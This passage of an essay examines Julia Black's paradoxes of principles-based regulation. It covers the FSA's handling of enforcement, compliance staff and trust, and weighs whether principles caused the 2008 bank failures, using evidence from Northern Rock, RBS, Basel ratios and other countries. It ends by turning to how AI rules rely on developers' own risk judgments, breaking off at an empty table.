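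Consultants can have the same effect without any official guidance. Treating Customers Fairly brought work to large accounting and consulting firms such as Deloitte and PwC, law firms and small specialists. A consultant who has seen how one bank monitors its sales staff can sell a version of that system to another. To make the system fit many clients, the consultant describes it in general terms as a process with controls, reports and audits. Clients find this reassuring because it resembles what they already have. Black draws on the accounting scholar Michael Power, who traced how consultants spread a framework for internal controls from the early 1990s until it became the standard approach to risk management in companies and public bodies.

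She has less evidence for the FSA's programme. No one had yet studied in detail how firms carried it out, and she relied on anecdotes about an "arms race" between financial institutions and on consultants' advertisements. Her account is plausible and consistent with the spread of test customers before the FSA required them, but it does not establish how similar firms' systems became.

Fear of the regulator also does not explain how the failed banks behaved. Northern Rock and RBS had to follow the FSA's principles and still took enormous risks. Schwarcz's argument depends on a firm expecting that it may be held liable, and large banks had little reason to expect this over their strategy. The same principles could therefore make a firm overcautious about selling savings products while barely restraining its funding or takeovers.

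### How a shared reading forms, breaks and goes wrong

People come to read principles alike mostly by discussing particular cases. The Australian inspectors met after each visit and went through the evidence on every standard. In the study, the team and the nurse then compared their ratings and explained their differences. Sometimes one persuaded the other, or both changed their minds. Agreement on "homelike environment" rose from 88% to 94% after they talked. AIM's community developed in a similar way, through years of repeated dealings among the Exchange, companies and advisers.

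Agreement on how to read principles is local and easily disturbed. Braithwaite and Braithwaite measured agreement only between inspectors from the same state, and their fieldwork led them to suspect serious inconsistency between states. Newcomers to AIM did not share its unwritten understandings, so the Exchange had to write some of them down when it restated the market's rules in 2007.

In the United States, distrust had a similar effect on nursing-home standards for decades. Owners complained when their home failed a broad standard that a similar home had passed. Consumer groups thought vague standards were unenforceable, and federal officials believed that state inspectors used the vagueness as an excuse to do nothing. All of them wanted narrower standards, so legislators and officials kept splitting the broad ones into more specific ones. Braithwaite and Braithwaite warn that without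 some sense of community, broad standards let the stronger side impose its own reading.

A group can also agree and be wrong. Braithwaite and Braithwaite compare this to a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, so everyone who uses it gets the same wrong measurement. They found that American inspectors mostly passed homes where half the residents were tied up or sedated. They judged that over 90% of the American homes they saw would have failed the Australian standard on restraint. Australia's own record since then does not prove success. Sheehy (2019) reports in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* that inspectors had found 45 of the company's 72 Australian homes failing health and safety standards.

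Banks and their supervisors may have made this kind of misreading before 2008 by taking an approved model's output as good evidence that a bank was safe. Black does not draw this inference in her 2008 article, but it fits the cases of Bear Stearns and the SEC, which made the same mistake about secured lending, and UBS, whose risk reports misled its own managers. Five years of good backtests had also given people little reason to doubt the trading models.

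Other evidence suggests that banks and supervisors did not share a belief in the banks' default estimates. Banks' estimates for the same borrowers differed widely, and the interest rates that German banks charged suggest that they did not believe their own low figures. If banks and supervisors shared a mistaken view, it was probably that default risk deserved more attention than funding. More precise wording would not have helped, because the capital formula was already exact. When the FSA approved Northern Rock's models, investors, who had no part in the approval, had been marking down the bank's shares for four months.

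## How principles depend on enforcement, compliance staff and trust

Even a firm that interprets a principle exactly as its regulator does can decide to ignore it. Black's remaining four paradoxes concern what might stop the firm from doing so: enforcement, its compliance staff, its ethics, and trust between the firm and the regulator.

### Too little enforcement and too much

Without enforcement, principles are only advice, and critics already suspected that they were a soft option. The FSA therefore had to punish some breaches to make firms take the principles seriously. But heavier penalties also make interpretive risk, the danger of misreading a principle in good faith, more serious for firms, which then press for detailed rules instead.

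Black describes two ways to reduce interpretive risk. The regulator can make firms less likely to misread a principle, mainly through guidance, or it can reduce the consequences of a misreading by being more lenient with firms that tried to comply. In discussing the second, Black and colleagues distinguish certainty from predictability. A firm has certainty when it knows what a principle requires, and predictability when it knows how the regulator will respond if it misreads the principle. Firms can tolerate considerable uncertainty about meaning if they know that the regulator will accept any reasonable reading.

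Black and colleagues therefore suggested a formal defence for firms that had taken all reasonable steps to interpret and apply a principle in good faith. The FSA proposed a less generous test in 2007, based on whether a reasonable firm in the same position would have realised the risks it faced if it had thought about the question. Suppose a firm thinks hard about a new product, sees that the FSA might object, and goes ahead for sound reasons. The defence would probably protect the firm, but under the FSA's test its careful thinking could count against it.

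Two FSA cases gave firms reason to worry. In February 2007 the FSA penalised the Nationwide Building Society, relying partly on an FSA report on information security that had never been formal guidance. It also fined Deutsche Bank for breaking rules that did not apply to the bank, because the bank's internal policy was to follow them anyway. A firm that set itself a higher standard than the law required could therefore give the FSA more to enforce.

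In July 2007 the FSA reported "considerable opposition" to some of its enforcement proposals (*Decision Procedure and Penalties Manual and the Enforcement Guide*, 2007). It thought much of this came from uncertainty about the role of enforcement under principles. Firms wanted to know, for example, how far the FSA would rely on its own public statements and past settlements. Their reaction fits Black's account, since the FSA was by then bringing more cases on principles alone. But other figures for the same period (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority Publishes Annual Report For 2007/08*) make it hard to say that enforcement as a whole had become tougher.

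| | 2006–07 | 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of enforcement actions based only on principles | 30% | 44% |
| Total fines | £14.66 million | £4.45 million |
| Individuals banned from regulated work | 10 | 30 |

The FSA said fines fell because it had not concluded any market conduct cases that year. Enforcement was a fairly small part of its work, at about 12% of its budget according to the law firm K&L Gates, and the FSA insisted that it was not an "Enforcement-led regulator". The rise from 30% to 44% shows that it had become more willing to rely on principles in the cases it brought, but not that a large bank had much reason to fear a case about its funding or strategy.

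### The compliance trap

A regulator may enforce too little because it lacks political support. The Australian legal scholar Christine Parker argues in *The “Compliance” Trap* (2006) that a business that sees a fine merely as a cost has not accepted that its conduct was wrong, so it has little commitment to obeying the law in future. A skilful regulator can make clear when it imposes a penalty that the conduct was wrong as well as illegal.

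Enforcement that treats lawbreaking as morally wrong works only if other people share that judgment. Parker describes a "compliance trap" that regulators face when politicians don't share it. If regulators enforce the law firmly, businesses see them as unfair, and big ones lobby to weaken them. Most regulators avoid this conflict by enforcing the law "softly", and therefore ineffectively.

Black thinks principles make the trap more dangerous because they leave more to argue about. An inspector who finds a fire door of the wrong size can point to the rule that specifies the size, but one who thinks a factory lacks "a safe system of work" has to persuade the firm to accept that reading. A firm that doubts the regulator's authority will contest it. Much financial regulation also concerns conduct that few people would call immoral, such as borrowing heavily from other banks while the loans are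 still available.

Political support can decide whether a regulator enforces a broad principle. The FSA's predecessor, the Securities and Investments Board, relied on general duties to give suitable advice when it ordered firms to review pensions they had missold. Firms complained that it was changing the standard retrospectively, since they had sold these pensions for years without regulators acting. But the Board was determined and had some political backing, so the review went ahead. The FSA also had broad principles for supervising large banks before 2008, but politicians were pressing it to be less intrusive.

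Detailed rules would not have freed the FSA from this pressure. Black notes that critics have also accused Canadian securities regulators of lax enforcement, although their rules were detailed. Regulators can also become tougher without a change in the law, as the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority did after the insurer HIH collapsed.

Responsive regulation, in which penalties rise gradually, is meant to avoid both extremes. Parker and Nielsen (2011) studied businesses that had dealt with Australia's competition regulator. Their findings supported the theory, but only a minority of the businesses saw the regulator as responsive. A regulator may therefore choose the right approach and still fail to convince firms that it is responsive.

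### What principles ask of compliance staff

Compliance officers work inside a firm to see that it obeys its regulator. A detailed rule helps them say no, because they can show a trader or sales manager the words that forbid a plan. If they have only a principle, they have to argue that the plan is unfair or imprudent, often against someone who earns far more money for the firm. To do this, they need good judgment and senior managers who will back them.

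This is the source of Black's internal management paradox. Principles can give a strong compliance department a larger role, including a say in strategy, but they can overload a weak one. She thought many departments were not ready, and cited *Protecting the Brand*, a survey of financial institutions by the consultancy PwC. In it, 30% of respondents said their board's incomplete acceptance or understanding of the role of compliance was a significant obstacle. More than 40% said their systems for managing operational risk, which includes legal and compliance risk, were significantly less developed than their systems for market and credit risk.

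The survey's obvious weakness is that PwC sold compliance advice and had an interest in finding that firms needed it. Its results are still believable, since financial institutions had little reason to exaggerate their shortcomings. They also fit what UBS's losses later showed about the low status of risk staff. But they do not show that detailed rules would have made these departments stronger. Black points out that the main studies of what makes internal compliance effective hardly mention the form of the rules.

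According to the law firm CMS, the FSA wanted a bank's risk officer after the crisis to have the same stature as the head of a business unit, and expected the main board to include an executive director with sole responsibility for risk.

The FSA's own staff faced the same difficulty. The National Audit Office (2007) observed that principles gave supervisors and enforcement staff more responsibility for judgments and decisions. The FSA planned to spend an extra £50 million over three years on improving the organisation, including training, but it had also been cutting supervisors. Firms told Black and colleagues that the FSA's policy staff, who had designed the approach, were much more willing to discuss what a principle meant than the supervisors and enforcers who had to apply it.

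### When a breach has a price

A principle such as "treat customers fairly" should lead a firm to ask what is right for its customers. Black's ethical paradox is that it can also lead the firm to ask what harm it would suffer if it were wrong. The firm cannot be sure how the regulator will interpret the principle, so its compliance staff become managers of interpretive risk, estimating how likely the regulator is to object and how much damage an objection would do. Black argues that "non-compliance becomes an option" once they make that calculation.

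According to Black, leading consultancies advised firms to weigh the risk of breaching a requirement against the cost of avoiding a breach. They also warned that a firm with very little appetite for this risk might end up with an internal manual longer than the FSA's rulebook. The FSA itself recommended a "risk-based approach" to money laundering and to checking the work of sales advisers.

A firm with thousands of sales advisers cannot watch them all equally closely, so it is sensible to concentrate on those most likely to mislead customers. It is dangerous for a firm to use the same risk-based method to decide whether to do something it believes is a breach.

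Citigroup had to give up its £9.96 million profit and pay a £4 million fine. Suppose another bank had considered a similar trade and looked only at those figures. It would keep £9.96 million if the regulator did nothing and lose £4 million if the regulator acted, so the trade would be worth making, on average, unless the chance of a penalty was above about 71%. Damage to the bank's reputation and the cost of an investigation would lower that threshold. But a regulator that only recovers the profit and adds a modest fine has to catch most breaches to make them unprofitable.

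Responsibility can also be lost between departments. Compliance staff often say that the business "owns" the risk of a breach and that they only advise on it, while the business may reply that it followed their advice. Black draws on the legal scholar Milton Regan, who warned that shifting ownership in this way can produce moral apathy, with nobody taking responsibility for whether the decision is right.

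Black admits that the same thing happens under detailed rules. Her sources include work on Enron's auditors, whose clients were subject to detailed American accounting standards. She thought principles might make the problem worse because they leave more to judgment, but said it was unclear whether they did. But research that Black and colleagues cite found that people subject to principles worry more about getting the answer wrong and are less inclined to look for loopholes, especially when penalties are high. If so, the effect of principles on a firm's ethics depends partly on how the regulator enforces them.

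By November 2009, the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, thought that real reform required changing the industry's culture as well as the rules. Corporate Law and Governance reports that he wanted the FSA to do more to assess whether senior executives could set a "strong ethical framework". This ability is hard for a supervisor to judge from outside, and harder when executives know they are being assessed.

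### Four kinds of trust

Black calls trust the "ultimate paradox" and thinks it could resolve many of the other paradoxes. She mostly treats it as a single quality of the relationship between regulator and firm. The banking cases suggest that it is useful to divide trust into at least four beliefs, because one can be justified when another is not.

A supervisor who lets a firm interpret a principle has to trust that the firm will try to achieve the principle's aim and not just look for the least demanding reading it can defend. German banks gave supervisors reason to doubt this by reporting lower default risks for the loans on which a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold.

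Principles-based regulation depends on managers' competence as well as their motives. UBS's managers did not want to lose money on mortgages, and nothing suggests that they understood the danger and hid it. A regulator could have trusted their honesty completely and still badly misjudged the bank.

Before the crisis, according to Black, the FSA readily trusted large firms' accounts of themselves. Even an accurate report can leave out what matters most. Northern Rock's low default rates were real, but they did not show whether it could keep borrowing. Regulators can remedy this by comparing a firm's account with evidence the firm does not control, such as its share price, the terms its lenders demand or the experience of its customers.

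The firm also has to trust the regulator not to punish a reasonable reading of a principle once the regulator knows the outcome and the public is angry. Otherwise the firm will be reluctant to ask whether a doubtful practice is acceptable, since the question may become evidence. Principle 11 required firms to be open with the FSA, but such a duty does little to produce the early, informal conversations that this kind of regulation depends on.

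Black and colleagues wanted supervisors to give "straight answers to straight questions" and to commit to a view on whether a firm's interpretation was acceptable. This would have reassured firms, but the FSA would have found it very hard to act against a firm if a practice its supervisor had approved later harmed customers. The supervisor might also have approved the practice on the basis of a misleading report. A regulator therefore has more need to trust the information firms give it if it promises to stand by its answers.

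### Does trust have to come first?

Black argues that principles-based regulation can help trust to grow, but that it cannot work unless some trust already exists. Supervisors who distrust a firm will check each decision it makes about what a principle requires, or demand detailed rules, so the firm gets no chance to show that it can use discretion well. A firm that distrusts its supervisors and expects punishment for misreading a principle will hide its doubtful cases, and supervisors who discover one will trust it even less.

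A regulator and a firm can build trust through repeated dealings, so the lack of it is a problem at the start rather than a true paradox. The regulator can give the firm discretion over something minor, check what the firm does with it, and allow more if the results are good. It can keep detailed rules in place in the meantime. In 2007 Black and colleagues took roughly this view. They thought that firms and the FSA could not know in advance how far they would trust each other, and would have to build that trust together under the new approach.

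Repeated dealings help only if the regulator can find out what the firm has done. Suppose a good relationship with its supervisors saves a firm £2 million a year, and the firm expects this to continue for ten years. Ignoring interest, the relationship is worth £20 million. If the firm could gain £5 million by hiding a problem, but supervisors were sure to discover it and withdraw their trust, the firm would do better to be open. If supervisors discovered only one hidden problem in ten, the expected loss would be £2 million, and hiding it would be profitable. Honesty is more profitable here only if the chance of discovery is above one in four. Some firms will be honest anyway, but a regulator cannot tell at the start which ones they are.

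The relationship between a firm and its supervisors also has to last, but Northern Rock's supervisors kept changing. Most small firms had no supervisor of their own and dealt with the FSA mainly through a call centre, which Black and colleagues saw as a particular obstacle to building trust. A bank close to failure may have no future dealings with its supervisors to protect, so its incentive to be open is weakest when they most need the truth.

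The FSA can check some kinds of conduct directly. If a firm says that its staff give suitable advice, the FSA can send people posing as customers and learn a good deal in a few weeks. It cannot test in the same way whether a bank would survive a crisis that comes once in several decades. Years of good results may only mean that nothing has gone wrong yet, as they did for banks' trading models before 2007. Supervisors can check the bank's figures and ask what would happen if its lenders withdrew, but they have to decide how much to trust its judgment before a crisis tests it. Black's paradox therefore looks like a start-up problem that a patient regulator could solve in the treatment of customers, but it is much closer to a real paradox for the risks that destroy banks.

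### What the FSA did when trust had gone

In a speech on 12 March 2009, Sants announced a different approach (the law firm Katten's *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* quotes it at length). "People should be very frightened of the FSA," he said. He still thought most people in the markets were decent, but he said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". The FSA would now call its approach "outcomes-focused" and practise "intensive supervision" backed by "credible deterrence".

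The remark about people without principles concerned motives, but much of the new programme addressed competence and the reliability of firms' reports. Supervisors were to "make judgments on the judgments of senior management" and act if they thought a firm's decisions would lead to trouble. Sants described this as a move from regulation based on observable facts to regulation based on judgments about the future. For large banks, it reversed the earlier practice, in which supervisors checked structures and left strategy to managers. To assess how firms treated customers, he preferred branch visits and test purchases over detailed reviews of the information that managers supplied.

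The FSA expected to hire 280 more supervisors and specialists by the end of 2009, an increase of 30%, and introduced tests for its existing supervisors. It also changed how it controlled their work, because Northern Rock had shown that FSA managers could not rely on the organisation's own account of its work. Its risk division now had to approve every plan for supervising a firm, and key supervisory meetings could not go ahead without a member of that division. Supervisors of the largest firms had to discuss their plans with economists and with other departments that dealt with the same firm.

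Some of the interventions went well beyond asking harder questions. According to MLex's *Speech* (2009), a summary of what Sants said that November, the FSA was testing more of firms' models, had made some banks and building societies compete less aggressively on price, and had kept some new ones out of the market. These steps may have prevented failures, but they also had a cost for savers and borrowers. The FSA acknowledged that regulators were not infallible, but if it wrongly stopped a risky strategy, the mistake would be hard to detect because nobody would find out whether the strategy would have succeeded.

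The FSA also began to interview firms' candidates for senior posts, holding 332 interviews between October 2008 and January 2010. Black writes that it rejected 25 candidates, but the FSA itself announced that 25 had withdrawn. Later figures make withdrawal more likely. Cover's *Regulator approves 99.9% of workers since financial crisis* reports that from April 2007 to the end of 2012 the regulator formally refused only 30 applications of all kinds, about one in 7,566, while firms withdrew more than 7,000. Many of the withdrawals followed close scrutiny by the FSA. A firm that expects a refusal has good reason to withdraw quietly, so the number of formal refusals greatly understates the regulator's influence.

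That influence was hard to challenge. Critics quoted in City AM's *Heavy-handed FSA ruffling recruiters* complained that the interview criteria were unclear and that the FSA could engage in "arm-twisting" over appointments. They thought firms would rarely appeal, because an unsuccessful appeal would become public. Firms had similarly complained that, under principles, they could not tell what the FSA wanted until it objected.

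Penalties rose as well. In May 2008 the FSA fined the chief executive of a listed company for the first time, although the amount was only £14,000. Paul Briant of the furniture retailer Land of Leather had let untrained sales staff sell insurance, and the company itself paid £210,000. The number of individuals banned from regulated work reached a record 58, according to Pinsent Masons' *FSA fines reach record high*, and Black reports that fines rose by another 53% in 2009–10. In March 2010 the FSA announced that it would base its fines on:

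- up to 20% of a firm's revenue from the business involved in the breach, over the relevant period;
- up to 40% of an individual's pay and benefits from the job involved, in cases other than market abuse;
- at least £100,000 as a starting point for individuals in serious cases of market abuse.

Linking fines to revenue makes it harder for a large firm to treat them as a minor expense. Fines on individuals grew faster than those on firms, but the typical fine on an individual was still well below £100,000 in 2010–11, according to Mondaq's *Trends in Regulatory Enforcement in UK Financial Markets*. All these figures measure the FSA's activity, not whether banks had become safer, which would take another crisis to test.

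The eleven principles stayed in the rulebook throughout, and the FSA went on bringing cases for breaches of principles alone, but its relationship with firms had changed. Black concluded in 2010 that trust "has gone", and that its loss might be fatal to principles-based regulation as a way of supervising firms. Yet the FSA still relied on managers. Sants said that they still had the main responsibility for running their firms and that supervisors could not work alone. Although he had just told managers to be very frightened, he needed them to tell supervisors about problems while there was still time to act.

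## Whether principles-based regulation caused the failures

By the time the FSA dropped the "principles-based" label in 2009, many people blamed principles for the crisis. *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (Ford 2010) cites the financial journalist Felix Salmon, who wrote in June 2009 that he was "a minority of one" in his newsroom because he still supported them. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, critics had blamed rules instead. The SEC's chairman told Congress that American accounting was "based on rules, and not on broad principles", and Congress ordered a study of a principles-based alternative.

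If principles-based regulation caused the bank failures, the same banks would have done better under the same supervisors with more detailed rules. This can't be tested directly, but evidence from inside the FSA and from other countries can rule out some versions of the claim.

### What the label covers

The story about Enron comes from Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*. He argued that "rule" and "principle" can describe a single provision but not a whole legal system. Provisions lie on a continuum between the two, and they change one another's effect. Company directors' broad duties to shareholders, for example, look like principles on paper, but courts have applied them so often that they now work much like rules. To classify a system, someone would have to list every provision and work out how regulators and courts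 apply them together.

Cunningham considered three reasons officials still liked to call their systems principles-based: to make firms more cautious, to encourage ethical conduct, or to compete with other jurisdictions. He found competition the most convincing explanation, and thought it made the label a form of misleading advertising. His examples included Delaware judges resisting federal company law and British Columbia challenging Ontario's dominance of Canadian securities regulation. The contest between London and New York fits the same pattern.

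On this view, "principles-based regulation caused the crisis" is too vague to be true or false. The FSA's handbook ran to thousands of pages, and banks' capital requirements came from an exact formula. But Cunningham was writing before the crisis, about company law, securities and accounting. Even if the label is a bad one, broad wording, deference to managers and reliance on internal models could each have done damage, and each needs to be tested separately.

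### Where the deference came from

Deference to managers is the most serious charge against principles-based regulation, because the FSA did leave large banks' strategy to the people running them. Black traces this deference to the Financial Services and Markets Act, which required the FSA to have regard to the responsibilities of firms' managers. The FSA's eleven principles contained no such instruction. The FSA explained early on that the Act's provision was meant to prevent unnecessary intrusion into firms' business, and increasingly cited it to defend its refusal to question managers' decisions. The duty applied to the regulator, and would have applied equally if the FSA had written only detailed rules for firms.

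*The Turner Review* (2009), which the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, wrote at the government's request, gives a broader explanation. According to the press release in Mondo Visione's *The Financial Services Authority Publishes "The Turner Review"* (2009), it identified three underlying causes: imbalances in the world economy, financial innovation of little social value, and serious deficiencies in the rules on banks' capital and liquidity. The review attributed all three to an "exaggerated faith in rational and self-correcting markets".

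This faith made close questioning by supervisors seem unnecessary. If shareholders and lenders will punish a reckless bank, a supervisor only has to check that its managers have proper systems and information. Turner told MPs that bankers, independent economists and regulators in other countries had all held this belief. In Britain it combined with political pressure for a light touch. Investment Executive quotes his later verdict that market discipline of banks' strategies had "often proved ineffective".

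Unlike the wording of the rules, Turner's account can explain why the SEC and the FSA, which had very different rulebooks, both saw dangers at large firms and failed to make them change course. It can also explain why the FSA supervised retail sales much more closely than wholesale banking under the same principles, because the political pressures differed.

The account also suited the FSA because it spread the blame widely. The Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* report was blunter and said that the FSA had "failed dreadfully" in supervising banks. A belief shared by most regulators and bankers can't explain why some banks failed and others survived, though it helps explain why supervisors did not stop the weak ones.

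### Principles that bank supervisors hardly used

Black wrote in 2010 that if Treating Customers Fairly showed what the FSA meant by principles-based regulation, then the FSA's supervision of banks' soundness was arguably not principles-based enough, the reverse of the usual accusation. In that retail programme the FSA questioned firms closely, demanded evidence and looked at results, but it never extended these practices to its supervision of large banks.

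Her description of the risk-scoring system that the FSA used to decide which firms and problems deserved supervisors' time supports this. One part of the organisation designed the system while another drafted the principles, and the people in charge came from different predecessor bodies, the Bank of England and the Securities and Investments Board. The system measured threats to the FSA's four statutory objectives and did not use the principles. Supervisors turned to the principles only after a risk had caused harm and the FSA was considering enforcement. The principle requiring "adequate financial resources" therefore had little influence on what supervisors looked for at a bank.

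This is strong evidence that principles did not mislead bank supervisors, because principles barely guided them. It is much weaker evidence that more use of principles would have saved the banks. Suppose a supervisor had told RBS in 2007 that its capital was inadequate under Principle 4. RBS could have replied that it met the international minimum, which the FSA itself had helped to negotiate. Once an official minimum exists, people tend to read a vague word like "adequate" as meaning that minimum. To insist on more capital, the supervisor would have needed unusual confidence and political backing that the FSA did not have.

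### Bad design or bad execution

In 2012 Black widened the question to four techniques that scholars group as "new governance": principles-based regulation, meta-regulation, risk-based regulation and enrolment. In risk-based regulation, a regulator concentrates its effort on the largest threats to its objectives. Enrolment means getting other organisations, such as credit rating agencies, to do part of the regulator's work. Black found that regulators using these techniques could be "out of touch or indulgent", and that enrolment could make the financial system more vulnerable.

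Both UBS and Basel II's standardised approach relied on credit ratings, which are a good example of that vulnerability. When many banks and their regulators depend on the same few agencies, one mistaken rating affects them all, and a downgrade can force them all to find capital or sell at the same time. Detailed rules do not avoid this problem. The part of Basel II that used ratings was precise, and a bank could follow it exactly and still be exposed to a mistaken rating.

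Black did not want regulators to return to detailed commands. Ford defends principles more strongly. She thinks the crisis shows what happens when regulators take a laissez-faire attitude, which would ruin any form of regulation. In *Macro- and Micro-Level Effects on Responsive Financial Regulation*, Ford (2011) argues that most of the regimes that allowed the crisis were plain self-regulation or deregulation, rather than "enforced self-regulation", in which firms write their own rules and a public regulator approves and enforces them.

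She set three conditions for principles to work:

- Regulators need enough staff, information and expertise to test what firms tell them, and they need to be sceptical.
- They have to reckon with complexity, and stop assuming that financial innovation is beneficial.
- They should be more independent of the industry and more varied in background, so that they do not all make the same mistake.

The cases fit these conditions well. Northern Rock's supervisors lacked staff and experience, and RBS's supervisors did not think independently of the prevailing view of what a regulator should question. UBS's losses came from securities too complex for its own risk staff to judge properly.

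But the argument can become circular. If a regime counts as principles-based only when its regulator is capable and sceptical, no failure can count against principles-based regulation. Supporters of detailed rules could likewise say that good rules, properly enforced, have never failed. A fairer test compares how each approach performs with ordinary regulators under ordinary political pressure, and some of the best evidence for that test comes from Ford herself. In 2009 she described oversight arrangements that were designed to be robust and flexible but lost their robustness in practice, while powerful firms used the flexibility for their own benefit. She added that reasoned discussion between regulator and firm breaks down when everyone's interests align, as they do in a boom.

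Ford, a leading defender of principles-based regulation, also conceded in 2010 that some requirements might work better as bright-line rules, at least in the short term, because such rules limit complexity and save regulators effort. Her example was capital requirements, the requirements that bear most directly on whether a bank survives.

### Simple limits and complicated ones

Supporters of principles often answer critics by saying that detailed rules failed too. The Basel standards did become more detailed, growing from 30 pages in Basel I to 347 in Basel II, according to *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech (Haldane and Madouros, 2012).

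Haldane and Madouros argued that regulators should also prefer simple rules when they know little about the future. A complicated model has many numbers to estimate, and with little data those estimates will reflect accidents of the past as well as lasting patterns. A large bank had to estimate several thousand default and loss figures for its loans, usually from 20 to 30 years of data, which is barely one cycle of boom and crisis.

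To test this, they compared two measures of a bank's strength before the crisis: the usual ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, and the leverage ratio, which does not adjust for risk. They counted government rescues of large banks as failures.

| | Large global banks | Insured US banks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of banks | About 100 | About 8,500, mostly small |
| Failures | 37 | 442 |
| Leverage ratio | Predicted failure; 1.2 percentage points lower on average at banks that failed | No significant link with failure |
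| Risk-weighted ratio | No significant link with failure | Predicted failure |

They also tried to predict which US banks would fail from five standard indicators, including capital, earnings and liquidity. When they fitted a model that combined all five to only 100 banks, it did worse on other banks than any single indicator, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than the liquidity indicator alone.

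The Chilean economist José De Gregorio replied at the same conference in *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012). He argued that the leverage ratio predicted failure mainly because most regulators had not limited it. Every bank has to meet the regulated ratio, so weak banks arrange their business to look acceptable on that ratio, and their weakness shows up in other measures. He thought the risk-weighted ratio would have been the better predictor if regulators had limited leverage instead. The American results fit his argument, because US banks already had a leverage limit. Haldane and Madouros had also mentioned this explanation, along with the possibility that risk weights work better for simple banks.

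Later work supports part of each view. In *The more the merrier*, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) tested three measures on large banks around the world: the leverage ratio, the risk-weighted capital ratio and a measure of stable funding. Among the 76 banks in the main test, the leverage ratio was the best single predictor of failure and the risk-weighted ratio the worst. In North America, where regulators had limited leverage before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio. To identify 85% of the banks that failed, a regulator using the leverage ratio alone would have needed a threshold of 5%. Using all three measures together, the regulator could have identified the same share with a leverage threshold of 4.15% and fewer false alarms.

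None of this is good evidence against the internal models that Basel II allowed for loans, because the ratios date from before the crisis, when most banks still used Basel I's fixed weights for ordinary lending and had models only for traded assets. Haldane and Madouros proposed removing internal models from the rules altogether, but their own data support that proposal less well than the German and American studies of biased estimates do.

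Their results also don't compare principles with rules, since both ratios are exact numbers. They proposed combining simpler limits and a shorter rulebook with fewer but more experienced supervisors who would use more judgment. Giving FSA supervisors a firm leverage limit and permission to question banks' strategies would have come close to this.

Simple limits can lose their effect quickly, according to Ellis, Giannetti and Jotikasthira (2026) in *The Stringency and Complexity of Post Crisis Bank Regulation*. They used a language model to rank regulatory changes in 21 countries between 1995 and 2025 by strictness (how tightly they constrained banks) and complexity (how hard they were to operate). After changes that were both strict and complex, banks' estimated capital shortfall in a severe market fall shrank by about 22% over two years. After strict but simple changes, the improvement faded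 within a year, perhaps because banks found ways around them. Bank shareholders did worst after changes that were complex but not strict, when bank shares fell about 16% behind the market. These results are preliminary and depend on a model's rankings, but they are a reason to doubt that one simple ratio would have been enough.

### Canada, Australia and other comparisons

No large bank in Canada or Australia failed in the crisis or needed capital from the government. Supervisors in both countries relied a good deal on broad standards and judgment. Cunningham cites a 2004 article in which Nicholas Le Pan, then Canada's superintendent of banks, described the country's approach to corporate governance as guidelines that "are not rules". Defenders of principles-based regulation can therefore point to two countries where a similar approach seems to have worked.

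Canada and Australia differed from Britain in many other ways. Canada generally limited a bank's assets to about 20 times its capital, a ratio Northern Rock far exceeded. Canadian banks also got more of their funding from ordinary depositors, and public insurance covered many of their mortgages. In Australia, the bank regulator had become tougher after the insurer HIH collapsed, and Chinese demand for minerals supported the economy. Australian banks borrowed heavily abroad, much as Northern Rock had relied on wholesale funding, but their government guaranteed that borrowing from October 2008. Any of these differences might explain why the banks survived, and two countries are too few to separate their effects.

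Canada's record is also easy to misread because different authorities regulate securities and banks. British Columbia's securities regulator experimented with principles, while a federal office supervised the soundness of the large banks. The banks' survival is therefore almost no evidence for or against British Columbia's approach or Ford's proposals for Canadian securities regulation.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. In 2005 the head of Ireland's financial regulator called the agency "a principles-based regulator" and spoke against rules-based systems. Three years later the Irish government had to guarantee the country's main banks, and it later rescued them. De Gregorio points out that Spain had large, strong regulators and a special rule that made banks build up reserves in good years, yet it suffered a deep crisis after a housing bubble and bad management at its savings banks.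 He thought the crisis might have been much worse without those rules. Chile still followed Basel I, did not let banks use internal ratings and banned many activities, but it had also learned from a severe banking crisis in the early 1980s.

The choice of country can make principles-based regulation look safe, as with Canada, or disastrous, as with Ireland. A handful of countries can't show how much difference principles make on average, but a single counterexample can refute a sweeping claim. Ireland shows that adopting principles is not enough to keep banks safe, and the 442 failed American banks show the same about detailed rules with a leverage limit.

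### The causal claims that survive

The best-supported claim is that the FSA's deference to managers contributed to RBS's failure, because the FSA could have challenged the bank's takeover of ABN AMRO. It is less certain that deference contributed to Northern Rock's failure, because that bank's funding model would have been slow to change.

It is also reasonable to argue that the lack of firm limits mattered, and this is the strongest argument against relying on principles alone. When a bank crosses a fixed limit, its supervisor has to act or explain why not. If nobody has decided what "adequate" means, nothing triggers that duty. Northern Rock's equity was 1.7% of its assets, so a leverage limit of 3%, the minimum that Basel III later set, would have required its supervisor to act or explain. That limit would not have fully solved the problem, though. Haldane and Madouros calculated that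 the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in this crisis, and politicians who wanted light-touch regulation might not have accepted even 3%.

Limits can also fail because firms trust them too much. In *A Meta-Regulatory Turn*, Scott mentions the view that firms depended on regulation to tell them what to do and assumed that anything not prohibited was acceptable. This view is directly opposed to the usual call for stricter rules. Bear Stearns met its capital and liquidity requirements until it collapsed, which shows how dangerous that assumption can be for a firm and its supervisors.

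Internal models contributed more clearly to UBS's trading losses than to the failure of a mortgage lender such as Northern Rock. Basel II's rules for ordinary loans took effect too late to explain most of banks' weakness in 2007.

It is harder to tell whether vague principles made the FSA more deferential. They may have made inaction easier to hide, but the SEC was just as passive under different rules, and the FSA was demanding with retail firms under the same principles. The principles seem to have let the FSA be as strict or as lenient as its own beliefs and the politicians overseeing it allowed.

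## Where AI rules rely on developers' own risk judgments

The FSA had the legal power to challenge RBS's strategy before 2008, while the SEC could only try to persuade Bear Stearns to take less risk. The powers of advanced AI regulators differ in a similar way. In every system covered here, the developer makes the first judgment about risk. The European Commission can reject that judgment, but US state authorities can do little more than check whether a developer has told the truth and kept its own promises.

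### The law in December 2026

| Rules | Adoption | Start |
|---|---|---|
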